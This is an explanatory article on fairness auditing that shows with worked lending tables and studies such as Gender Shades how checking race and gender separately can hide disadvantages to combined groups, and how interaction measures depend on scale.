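# Auditing sensitive attributes one at a time or jointly: interaction effects on model predictions and their explanations

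## What auditors check, and what it means to check attributes jointly

A fairness audit checks a computer model for unequal treatment of people who differ in race, gender, age or a similar characteristic. Most auditors check these characteristics one at a time, comparing men with women, then Black people with white people, then older people with younger ones. This is enough if being a woman changes the model's output by about the same amount whatever the woman's race. If it doesn't, the separate comparisons can miss a large disadvantage for Black women or lead auditors to attribute it to the wrong characteristic. A joint audit examines combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender together.

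### Models, sensitive attributes and audits

A predictive model takes facts about a person, called features, and returns a guess about something not yet known. A lender's model might take income, debts and payment history and return a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender then approves everyone who scores above some threshold. A learning algorithm, not a person, fits the scoring rule to the records of past borrowers. A large language model, which generates text, also acts as a predictive model when an employer asks it to rate a job applicant.

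A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic that is legally or morally suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. Which attributes count as sensitive varies by place and purpose. EU private anti-discrimination law covers racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age and sexual orientation (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023, *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*). An auditor in India would also want to check caste.

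A model can still treat groups differently after these attributes are deleted from its data, because other features, such as postcode for race, can carry the same information. The auditor therefore compares groups using the model's outputs for many people, each person's sensitive attributes and, where possible, what actually happened to them. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out two standards for this comparison that recur throughout the field.

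*Demographic parity* requires the model to give the favourable decision at the same rate in every group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. Demographic parity holds if the model approves 60 of each. If it approves 60 men and 45 women, the approval rates differ by 15 percentage points.

*Equalized odds* requires the approval rate to be the same in every group among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Take the lender that approves 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, and suppose that half of each group would repay. Of the approved men, 45 would repay and 15 would default. Of the approved women, 35 would repay and 25 would default. The model satisfies demographic parity but fails equalized odds, because the approval rates differ once applicants are separated by outcome. Among those who would repay, it approves 90% of men and 70% of women, and among those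 who would default, it approves 30% of men and 50% of women.

Conversely, if 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay, a model that approved exactly those people would satisfy equalized odds but miss demographic parity by 20 points. Hardt and colleagues count this in favour of equalized odds, since a perfectly accurate prediction never fails it. This is an advantage only if the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, and often there is no record at all. A lender, for example, does not find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Demographic parity (also known as statistical parity) is widely used where such records are missing, both in practice and in legal frameworks, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026).

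Neither definition limits the auditor to one attribute. Hardt and colleagues let the protected attribute take values of any kind, so both "woman" and "Black woman" could be values. Checking one attribute at a time is a persistent habit. Roy and colleagues found in 2023 that the vast majority of proposed methods assumed a single attribute. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM GerryMandering* that most audits of language models still examine one identity at a time.

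### The General Motors case

The question of checking attributes jointly comes from employment law. General Motors kept women out of most production work at its St. Louis assembly plant until May 1970. Some women worked in the cushion room, where the plant made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor. It hired 17 Black women for production jobs from 1970 to 1972 and another 137 in 1973. After a recession began, the workforce fell from 8,561 to 6,378 in January 1974. The union contract required the company to lay off the most recently hired workers first, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

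Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination. They argued that the seniority rule carried the plant's earlier exclusion of Black women forward into the layoffs. The case is famous for the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). The judge allowed the plaintiffs a race claim or a sex claim, "but not a combination of both", reasoning that a combined claim would be a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. The sex claim then failed, in part because General Motors had hired women before Title VII took effect. The judge wanted to merge the race claim with another race suit against the company, but dismissed the claim when the judge in that suit refused. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept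 this reasoning. It affirmed part of the judgment on other grounds and sent part of the case back.

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) showed that the women whose hiring defeated the sex claim were white. The court had treated their hiring as evidence about all women, which hid how Black women were treated. Crenshaw argued that if courts test for sex discrimination by looking at white women and for race discrimination by looking at Black men, the law protects Black women only as far as their experience matches that of one of those groups. An auditor who compares all women with all men, and then all Black people with all white people, can make the same mistake. Computer scientists use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a model that passes each separate test but treats people with some combination of attributes unequally.

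Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one direction, or from several at once, can cause an accident. She argued that Black women sometimes experience the same discrimination as white women, and sometimes the same discrimination as Black men. Often they experience both together, which she called double discrimination. Sometimes they experience discrimination aimed at them as Black women, which she described as "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". The last two cases matter most for a joint audit because they require different measurements.

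### How fast combined groups multiply

A combined group is the set of people who share particular values of two or more sensitive attributes, such as Black women or Muslim men over sixty. The judge in *DeGraffenreid* worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Whatever the legal merits of this concern, the number of groups does grow quickly. If each attribute has two values, *k* attributes divide the population into 2<sup>*k*</sup> groups, so three attributes give eight groups and ten give 1,024.

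An auditor may care about groups that fix only some attributes, such as Black women of any age, as well as groups that fix all of them. With three two-valued attributes, there are 6 groups defined by one attribute, 12 by two and 8 by all three, 26 in all. If the auditor checks only pairs, the number of groups grows more slowly as attributes are added, but the list can still be long. Rahul and colleagues gave 10,000 invented Indian personas six attributes, most with more than two values, and had 738 pairs of values to test even after leaving out every pair that fewer than 50 personas shared.

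Checking attributes jointly also makes each group smaller. Ten thousand people spread evenly over 1,024 groups come to about ten in each, and because real populations are not evenly spread, some groups will have fewer. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives these small group sizes as the reason it is not enough to relabel every combination as a new attribute and run the usual single-attribute methods.

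The difficulty is older than machine learning. Crenshaw described another case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, in which a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. The court would not let her represent white women or Black men, so she could not use the figures for all women or all Black employees to support her claim. The sample of Black women alone was too small to prove discrimination.

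### Marginal gaps, additive predictions and interactions

Take a hypothetical lender with 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of race and gender. The cells show the share it approves.

| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Women | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Both genders | 75% | 45% | 60% |

Single-attribute audits would find only what is in the outer column and bottom row. A *marginal gap* is the difference in average output between groups defined by one attribute. Here the marginal gap is 20 points for gender (70 against 50) and 30 points for race (75 against 45).

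The *additive prediction* is what a combined group's outcome would be if the separate effects of its attributes added up. For example, if a lender approves 80% of white men, 70% of white women and 60% of Black men, the approval rate is 10 points lower for women than for men among white applicants, and 20 points lower for Black applicants than for white ones among men. Subtracting both differences from 80% gives an additive prediction of 50% for Black women. The *interaction* is the actual outcome minus this prediction. If the lender approves 30% of Black women, the interaction is minus 20 points.

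The same 20-point interaction is also the difference between the gender gap among Black applicants (30 points) and the gap among white applicants (10 points). The marginal gender gap is the average of the two, which happens to be 20 points as well. An auditor who reported that women face a 20-point penalty would double the true figure for white women and understate it by a third for Black women.

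The size of an interaction depends on the baseline to which the separate effects are added. Rahul and colleagues, in their basic definition, start from the average for the whole population, which is 60% here. Women average 10 points below that and Black applicants 15 below, so adding the two effects predicts 35% for Black women, and the interaction is minus 5 points. This differs from the interaction measured from a reference group, even though the lender has not changed, because the averages for women and for Black applicants already include the low figure for Black women. Part of the joint effect is therefore counted in the separate ones. With four groups of equal size, the interaction measured from the population average is always a quarter of the one measured from a reference group, so when one is zero, the other is too. Both calculations add effects in percentage points, though an analyst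 might prefer to multiply ratios.

Discussions of intersectional bias often conflate whether the combined group fares worse with whether the attributes interact. These definitions separate the two questions. In the table the answer to both is yes, but changing the approval rate for Black women can make either answer no while the other stays yes. If the lender approved 50% of Black women, they would still be the worst-treated group, 30 points behind white men, but there would be no interaction. If it approved 65%, there would be an interaction of plus 15 points, and Black men would be the worst-treated group.

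Roy and colleagues give an example of each pattern from outside computing. A minimum height for security jobs disadvantages women and people from countries where average height is lower, and the two disadvantages add up for women from those countries. By contrast, a workplace ban on headscarves affects Muslim women in particular, and adding up its effects on Muslim men and on non-Muslim women would not predict this.

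A combined disadvantage is real whether or not it includes an interaction. Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and Rahul and colleagues base their test on that line, though they call it a working definition and not the theory's own. Crenshaw's account of double discrimination also allows for harms that simply add. Health researchers have encountered the same confusion between intersectionality and statistical interaction. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes intersectionality in their field as a framework for understanding power and difference, which a missing interaction does not refute. Health differences between combined groups are typically large and mostly additive. A Black woman whom the lender turns away is no less harmed if her disadvantage is just the sum of separate race and gender effects. The distinction still matters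 for diagnosis, because removing those separate effects would remove the whole disadvantage if there is no interaction, but might not if there is one.

### Explanations of a model's predictions

Comparing approval rates does not show how the model produces them. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because the tests use only the predictions, the outcomes and the protected attribute. The researchers prove that models with quite different inner structures can get identical results on every oblivious test. Auditors therefore often use post-hoc explanations, which they compute from a finished model without changing it.

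The most common type of explanation is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. If the lender's average score is 60 and one applicant scores 48, an attribution might assign +5 to income, −11 to existing debts and −6 to gender, which add up to the 12-point shortfall.

The two dominant attribution methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds the applicant's features one after another, and records how far each moves the score. A feature's effect can depend on which others have already been added, so SHAP averages over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which economists devised for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The number of feature sets to evaluate doubles with each extra feature, so software usually estimates the average from a sample. LIME makes many slightly altered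 copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Its attributions are the formula's coefficients.

*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) proposes that a credit decision could count as fair with respect to gender if gender has negligible importance in it. The paper measures importance across the whole population, by how much of the variation in decisions an input accounts for, and also scores sets of inputs, such as gender and ethnicity together. The usual SHAP or LIME output, by contrast, has one number per feature and none for pairs. If the lender's model used race and gender directly, this output would not show the 20-point interaction in the table separately. The interaction would either be included in the numbers for race and gender or be missing from the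 explanation.

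## How equal averages can hide unequal treatment of combinations

The average for women mixes white women and Black women in whatever proportions the data contain. Single-attribute audits rely on such averages, so they can miss gaps in opposite directions that cancel out. They can also show a gap in one attribute that actually comes from another attribute correlated with it.

### Gaps that cancel

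Lender A has 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of race and gender. The cells show the share it approves.

| Lender A | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Women | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both genders | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares applicants by sex alone or by race alone finds that Lender A approves half of each group, so both marginal gaps are zero. But the lender approves 60% of white men and 60% of Black women, compared with 40% of Black men and 40% of white women. Women are 20 points behind men among white applicants and 20 points ahead among Black applicants, and these gaps cancel in the average. The interaction is large. If we start from the 60% rate for white men and subtract 20 points for each attribute, the additive prediction for Black women is 20%, while their actual rate is 60%.

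Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" and designed an algorithm to search for the groups it affects. Their more extreme example is a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It accepts half of men, half of women, half of Black people and half of white people. If the true outcomes are unrelated to race and gender, its error rates also pass separate checks by race and by gender. The gerrymandering need not be deliberate, since Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

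Exact cancellation requires strict conditions, though. With four groups of equal size, the gaps by race and by gender can both be zero only if white men have the same approval rate as Black women, and Black men have the same rate as white women. A lender that disadvantaged only Black women would show a gap by race and a gap by gender.

Unequal group sizes make it much easier to miss a small group. Suppose a lender approves 192 of 400 white men (48%), 208 of 400 white women (52%), 48 of 80 Black men (60%) and 2 of 20 Black women (10%). The approval rate is exactly 50% for men, for women, for white applicants and for Black applicants. Black women receive eight fewer approvals than they would at a 50% rate, but eight extra approvals for white women offset this in the women's average, and eight extra for Black men offset it in the average for Black applicants.

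Conversely, *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) points out that a model that is fair across groups defined by all the attributes together is also fair across all coarser groups. The rate for a coarse group is a weighted average of the rates for the finer groups inside it, so if the finer rates are all equal, the coarse rates are equal too.

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, show when separate audits are enough. They compare groups by the ratio of their approval rates. If the attributes are independent of each other in the population, and also among people who get the same decision, the largest ratio between combined groups is at most the product of the largest ratios for the separate attributes. Lender A meets the first condition but not the second, because 60% of the men it approves are white, compared with 40% of the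 women it approves.

Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet both conditions. Algebra shows why for a yes/no decision and two attributes. Let *p* be the overall approval rate, and let two groups, such as women and Black applicants, have approval rates of *p* + *x* and *p* + *y*. Under both conditions, the approval rate for Black women would be (*p* + *x*)(*p* + *y*)/*p*, and their refusal rate would be (1 − *p* − *x*)(1 − *p* − *y*)/(1 − *p*). These rates add up to 1 + *xy*/[*p*(1 − *p*)], but they must add up to 1, so at least one of *x* and *y* is zero. The result therefore covers only cases where at most one of the two attributes has a marginal gap.

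### A gender gap that comes from race

Lender B approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, regardless of gender. But 75 of its 100 female applicants are Black, compared with 25 of its 100 male applicants.

| Lender B | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% of 75 | 40% of 25 | 55% of 100 |
| Women | 60% of 25 | 40% of 75 | 45% of 100 |
| Both genders | 60% of 100 | 40% of 100 | 50% of 200 |

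An audit by gender finds that women are approved for loans 10 points less often than men. This gap is real, but it comes entirely from race. Black applicants are approved 20 points less often than white applicants of the same gender, and their share is 50 points higher among women than among men, which lowers women's average by 10 points. If the lender responded by approving women of each race 10 points more often, men and women would both average 55%. Black applicants would still be 20 points behind white applicants of the same gender, and women would now be 10 points ahead of men of the same race.

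Correlation can even reverse a gap. If Lender B approved 65% of white women and 45% of Black women, it would approve women of each race more often than men of the same race, but the overall approval rate would still be 50% for women and 55% for men. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Ruess cites it to argue that auditors should not consider characteristics only one at a time.

The same correlation can produce an apparent interaction where none exists. Women in the table average 5 points below the overall rate of 50%, and Black applicants average 10 points below it. Adding both gaps to the overall rate predicts 35% for Black women, but their actual rate is 40%. The apparent 5-point interaction arises because the gender gap already includes part of the racial gap. If the gaps are measured from white men's rate instead, the additive prediction is 40% and the interaction is zero.

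One simple joint measure is the min-max ratio, the lowest approval rate of any combined group divided by the highest (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021, *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*). It is 40/60, or 0.67, for both lenders, which is below the 0.8 in the US "four-fifths" guideline for comparing selection rates. The ratio reveals both disparities, but it doesn't show that Lender A's comes entirely from interaction and Lender B's entirely from race.

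### Dividing up the variation

Engineers use Sobol' indices to find which inputs drive the output of a complicated computer model. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, apply them to sensitive attributes. The indices divide up the variance of the output, which is its average squared distance from the mean. If race and gender are independent and are the only inputs, the variance *V* splits into three parts:

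*V* = *V*<sub>gender</sub> + *V*<sub>race</sub> + *V*<sub>interaction</sub>

*V*<sub>gender</sub> is the variance of the averages for men and women, so it is zero when the marginal gender gap is zero. *V*<sub>race</sub> works the same way. *V*<sub>interaction</sub> is whatever remains. Dividing by *V* gives the indices:

- The *first-order index* of gender is *V*<sub>gender</sub>/*V*, the share due to gender alone.
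- The *interaction index* of race and gender is *V*<sub>interaction</sub>/*V*.
- The *total index* of gender is (*V*<sub>gender</sub> + *V*<sub>interaction</sub>)/*V*, the share that involves gender in any way.
- The *joint index* of the pair is the share that race and gender account for together, including their separate effects.

The table applies them to three lenders, using each group's approval rate as the output. The first is the lender from the opening section, which approved only 30% of Black women. The last is Lender B with equal numbers in each group, so race and gender are uncorrelated.

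| | Gender, first-order | Race, first-order | Interaction | Gender, total | Race, total | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening section's lender | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Lender A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lender B, equal groups | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bénesse and colleagues illustrate the problem with an output *Y* = *S*<sub>1</sub> × *S*<sub>2</sub>, where the two sensitive attributes are independent. Suppose each attribute is −1 for half the population and +1 for the other half. The average of *Y* is zero for either value of *S*<sub>1</sub>, because *S*<sub>2</sub> is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the same holds with the attributes swapped. Both first-order indices are therefore zero, but the pair determines *Y* completely, so the joint index is 1. Lender A's approval rate follows this pattern. It is 50 + 10 × *S*<sub>1</sub> × *S*<sub>2</sub>, where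 men and white applicants are coded as +1.

The result requires attributes that average zero. If they take values of 0 and 1, *Y* is 1 only for people who have both attributes, such as Black women. The variance then splits equally among gender, race and their interaction. So when a model singles out one combined group, separate audits detect part of the effect.

Bénesse and colleagues also state, as their Proposition 3, that if the total index of one attribute is zero, the model is intersectionally fair for every combination that includes it. This is only half right. A zero total index for gender does rule out every interaction involving gender, since the total is a sum of variances and none of them can be negative. But race can still affect predictions on its own, and in Ruess's formula the total index of a pair includes every component that involves either attribute, including *V*<sub>race</sub>.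 Lender B with equal groups is a counterexample. Its total index for gender is zero, but the total index for the pair is 1, and Black women are 20 points behind white men.

The paper uses "intersectional fairness" in two senses. Its formal definition requires that the attributes together have no influence on the output, and Lender B does not meet it. A later remark limits the term to interactions, and the proposition is true in that sense.

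When attributes are correlated, the variance can no longer be divided as cleanly among them. Bénesse and colleagues therefore calculate each index both with and without the attribute's influence through correlated inputs. For Lender B's actual applicants, the first-order index of gender is 0.25 with that influence included and zero without it. Bénesse and colleagues call this kind of indirect influence "bouncing" and give the example of a college where gender affects admission only because men and women apply to different departments.

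The index can be small even when the gap between groups is large. The table above uses approval rates, but an auditor might compute the index from the yes/no decisions, which vary mostly between applicants in the same group. Lender A's 20-point gaps account for only 4% of the variance in its decisions. For the lender that approved 2 of 20 Black women, race and gender together account for about 2%, because the index gives little weight to a small group. Ruess's proposal to call a decision fair if an attribute has negligible importance would therefore need a very strict definition of negligible.

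### What separate audits would have found in *Gender Shades*

Researchers often cite *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) for the danger of separate audits. Ruess, for example, cites it to support the point that a decision can appear fair when judged on individual characteristics. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces into lighter and darker skin using a six-point scale from dermatology. Each of the four combinations of gender and skin tone made up between 21% and 30% of the set.

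| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

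Separate audits would have found gaps in all three products, ranging from 8.1 to 20.6 points by gender and from 11.8 to 19.2 points by skin type, so this is not fairness gerrymandering. Buolamwini and Gebru claim only that the separate analyses "do not present the whole story".

The joint audit showed how large the problem was and whom it affected. Microsoft's error rate for all women was 10.7%, about half the rate for darker-skinned women and six times the rate for lighter-skinned women. For Face++, an audit by skin type alone would have found an error rate 11.8 points higher for darker-skinned people. The gap was 28.5 points among women, but there was almost none among men (0.7% against 0.8%). The error rates for darker-skinned women also exceed their additive predictions, by 13 points for Microsoft, 29 for Face++ and 16 for IBM. These interactions are measured in percentage points, and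 the results could differ on another scale.

The African and European photographs differed in quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South African members alone. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Separate audits of gender and skin type would still have shown both disparities. The group sizes imply an error rate of about 20% for women and 11% for darker-skinned people, compared with zero for men and for lighter-skinned people.

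In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the products in August 2018 and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Communications of the ACM reported that two companies outside the original audit, Amazon and Kairos, still had error rates as high as 31% for this group. It also notes that the comparison doesn't prove the first audit caused the improvement.

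The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) found a similar pattern in the software British police use to search the Police National Database for a face. The laboratory searched for people who were not in its test database, so any match was false. At one threshold setting, the software returned a match in 3.8% of searches for women and 1.5% for men, and in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 0.04% for white people. Both gaps were statistically significant.

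The rate of false matches was 9.9% for Black women but only 0.4% for Black men, which is below the overall average of 2.7%. An auditor who saw only the earlier figures would wrongly conclude that Black people in general faced a high rate. Among Asian people, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though this difference could be due to chance. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) announced a replacement algorithm that, at suitable settings, showed no significant differences between demographic groups.

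### Models that predict a number

Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) extended the comparison to regression, where a model predicts a number such as income, in *Intersectional Divergence*. They trained a model made of many decision trees on each of three US datasets and measured its average error by race, first for everyone and then separately for men and women. In the table, a positive figure means a larger error for white people. For the income data, it means a larger error for people who are neither Black nor Hispanic.

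| Difference in average error by race | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores (COMPAS) | +1.0% | −1.4% | +13.9% |
| Income (NLSY79) | +26.8% | +48.6% | −3.3% |
| Undergraduate grades (LSAC) | −14.1% | −16.3% | −12.8% |

The risk scores come closest to fairness gerrymandering. An audit by race alone finds a difference of only 1%, but the error is 13.9% larger for white women than for non-white women. The overall difference stays near zero partly because women make up about a fifth of the non-white people in the data, so non-white women's low error rate barely affects the average. The finding is tentative because it comes without a margin of error and the smallest combined group has 759 people, of whom about 150 would have been in the test data.

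For income, the audit by race shows a large gap, but the gap exists only among men. Some of it may reflect higher earnings, since Germino and colleagues measured errors in dollars, and errors tend to be larger for larger incomes. For grades, the gap is similar for men and women, so the audit by race alone is reasonably accurate for both.

Averaging over different outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. Germino and colleagues give the example of a financial firm whose model predicts clients' risk with the same average error for two groups. For one group, the errors fall mainly on high-risk clients, where mistakes cost the most.

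Their measure, Intersectional Divergence, accounts for this by giving every outcome a relevance between 0 and 1. At each relevance cutoff, it subtracts the mean squared error of the best-predicted combined group from that of the worst, using only cases at or above the cutoff. The score is the sum of these differences over all cutoffs, so zero means the groups have equal mean squared error at every cutoff. Like the min-max ratio, it measures the gap between groups and does not test for an interaction.

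In the income data, Germino and colleagues treated the highest incomes as highly relevant. They found that the model predicted more than $150,000 only for men who were neither Black nor Hispanic and for Black or Hispanic women, the same diagonal pattern as Lender A's. It never predicted that much for Black or Hispanic men, or for women who were neither Black nor Hispanic, although some people in both groups earned it.

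## Adding up two effects versus a true interaction

A group defined by several attributes can fare worse because the disadvantages tied to each attribute add up or because the attributes interact. Computer scientists often call both patterns intersectional unfairness. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, argue that the two are distinct in legal and social theory, and test whether the usual metrics can distinguish them.

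### Four types of discrimination

Let *P*<sub>11</sub> be the approval rate for Black women, *P*<sub>10</sub> for white women, *P*<sub>01</sub> for Black men and *P*<sub>00</sub> for white men. Kanubala and Valera measure the interaction with this contrast:

*P*<sub>11</sub> − *P*<sub>10</sub> − *P*<sub>01</sub> + *P*<sub>00</sub>

This is the interaction from the opening section, measured from white men's rate. Kanubala and Valera combine it with the two marginal gaps to define four types of discrimination:

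- *Single-axis discrimination* has one marginal gap and a contrast of zero.
- *Multiple discrimination* has both marginal gaps and a contrast of zero.
- *Intersectional discrimination* has a contrast other than zero and no marginal gaps.
- *Compounded discrimination* has both marginal gaps and a contrast other than zero. Kanubala and Valera also put cases with an interaction and only one marginal gap here.

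The table shows a hypothetical lender of each type, with equal numbers of applicants in the four groups. The intersectional lender is Lender A from the previous section.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Gender gap | Race gap | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
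| Intersectional | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 | +40 |
| Compounded | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 10 | 10 | −20 |

The definition of intersectional discrimination is very narrow. The lender in the last row disadvantages only Black women, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear the term. But this case counts as compounded discrimination, because the low rate for Black women lowers the averages for women and for Black applicants.

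One of Kanubala and Valera's examples doesn't fit either. They cite Weichselbaumer's finding that employers invited Turkish women to interviews less often than women with German-sounding names, and invited Turkish women who wore a headscarf even less often. Turkish women were at a disadvantage even without the headscarf, so this is at most compounded discrimination. *Parris v Trinity College Dublin*, a case about age and sexual orientation, fits better because, according to Kanubala and Valera, neither attribute alone would have caused the harm.

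### Testing the metrics on invented loans

Kanubala and Valera generated five sets of 10,000 loan applicants, one for each type of discrimination and one with no bias. Each applicant had a 50% chance of being a woman and, independently, a 50% chance of being Black. The simulation then drew each applicant's education, income and savings, and the size and length of the loan. Income depended partly on education, and savings partly on income. An applicant got the loan if a score built from these features passed a threshold. Three coefficients shifted the threshold: one for all women, one for all Black applicants and one for Black women only.

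| Data set | Women | Black applicants | Black women only | Total for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

The loan decisions were scored with four metrics. *Demographic disparity* is one minus the min-max ratio. *Slift* is based on the largest ratio between the approval rates of any two combined groups, while *elift* compares each group's rate with the overall rate. *Subgroup unfairness* multiplies the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population.

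They also trained a classifier on each data set and scored its predictions with eight metrics. One was smoothed differential fairness, which Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) developed in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. It works much like slift, with an adjustment for small groups.

The scores for the loan decisions were generally lowest on the single-axis data, higher on the intersectional data, higher again on the multiple data, and highest on the compounded data. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics respond more strongly to additive bias than to interaction, and Rahul and colleagues cite their paper for this conclusion.

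The evidence for that ranking is weak. Kanubala and Valera drew each data set only once and report only rescaled scores. For each metric, the data set with the lowest score gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. They take the near-zero scores on the unbiased data as proof that the metrics raise no false alarms, but the lowest-scoring data set would get a zero whatever its raw score.

The coefficients also make the ranking hard to interpret. The compounded data have the largest total effect on Black women, so they should come first on almost any measure of the gap between groups, but the position of the multiple-discrimination data is harder to explain. Demographic disparity and slift depend only on the highest and lowest approval rates, and a total effect of 2.00 should push those rates further apart than one of 1.75. From the coefficients alone, both metrics should score the intersectional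 data above the multiple-discrimination data and level with the single-axis data. Something else in the simulation must account for the reported order. One candidate is bias that reaches the decision through education and income, which can't be ruled out because the paper does not report the strength of those effects.

In another test, Kanubala and Valera set the separate effects to zero and gradually strengthened the interaction, and all four metrics rose steadily. The metrics rose in the same way when the separate effects grew and the interaction stayed at zero. So the metrics do respond to interaction, but an auditor can't tell from the score which kind of bias produced it.

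The four hypothetical lenders show the same thing without a simulation. Each lender's highest group approval rate is 60% and its lowest is 40%, so all four have a demographic disparity of 0.33 and a ratio behind slift of 1.5. Elift and subgroup unfairness also don't distinguish the first three lenders, because all three approve half of applicants overall and their best- and worst-treated groups are 10 points from that average. The compounded lender scores higher on these two metrics because the approval rate for Black women is 15 points below its overall rate of 55%.

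For their classifier results, Kanubala and Valera used logistic regression, which adds up the separate effects of its input features. Without a feature for the combination of race and gender, and they do not mention one, the model cannot fully reproduce an effect that applies only to Black women. It may therefore have weakened the interaction before the metrics measured it.

### Interaction depends on the scale

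The contrast adds effects in percentage points, but logistic regression adds them in log-odds. The odds of approval are the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 25% chance is odds of 1/3. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding log-odds means multiplying odds.

Suppose a lender approves 50% of white men, and being a woman and being Black each cut the odds of approval to a third. White women and Black men then have odds of 1/3, or a 25% chance, and Black women have odds of 1/9, or a 10% chance. Being Black has the same effect on the odds for women as for men, so there is no interaction in log-odds. But in percentage points, each attribute alone lowers the approval rate by 25 points. Adding the two effects gives a predicted rate of 0% for Black women, and the actual rate is 10%, so the interaction is plus 10 points. Each attribute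 alone also halves the approval rate, so multiplying the effects gives a predicted rate of 12.5% for Black women, slightly above the actual 10%.

| Scale | Predicted rate for Black women | Actual rate | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0% | 10% | Positive |
| Log-odds | 10% | 10% | None |
| Ratio of approval rates | 12.5% | 10% | Negative |

The interaction is positive because approval rates cannot keep falling by 25 points. If the lender approved 40% of white men and cut the odds in the same way, adding the two effects would give a rate below zero for Black women. The positive interaction does not mean that the lender favours Black women, whom it approves at a fifth of the rate for white men.

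*A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) gives a real example from epidemiology. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.5% for those with both exposures. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline risk predicts about 1.5% for people with both, a third of the actual figure. Multiplying the baseline by the separate risk ratios, 8.6 for smoking and 6.1 for asbestos, predicts 5.8%, which is too high. According to the tutorial, two exposures that both affect an outcome must interact on at least one of these scales, additive or multiplicative. If a report of an interaction doesn't name the scale, readers therefore learn little more than that both exposures matter.

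The interaction in the *Gender Shades* results also depends on the scale. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 16 percentage points above the additive prediction. On a ratio scale, the interaction is negative, because the error rate for darker-skinned people was about 5 times the rate for lighter-skinned people among women (34.7% against 7.1%), but 40 times among men (12.0% against 0.3%). The figure of 40 is unreliable, since 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men is about one photograph, but the interaction would still be negative if the product had misclassified a few more of these men.

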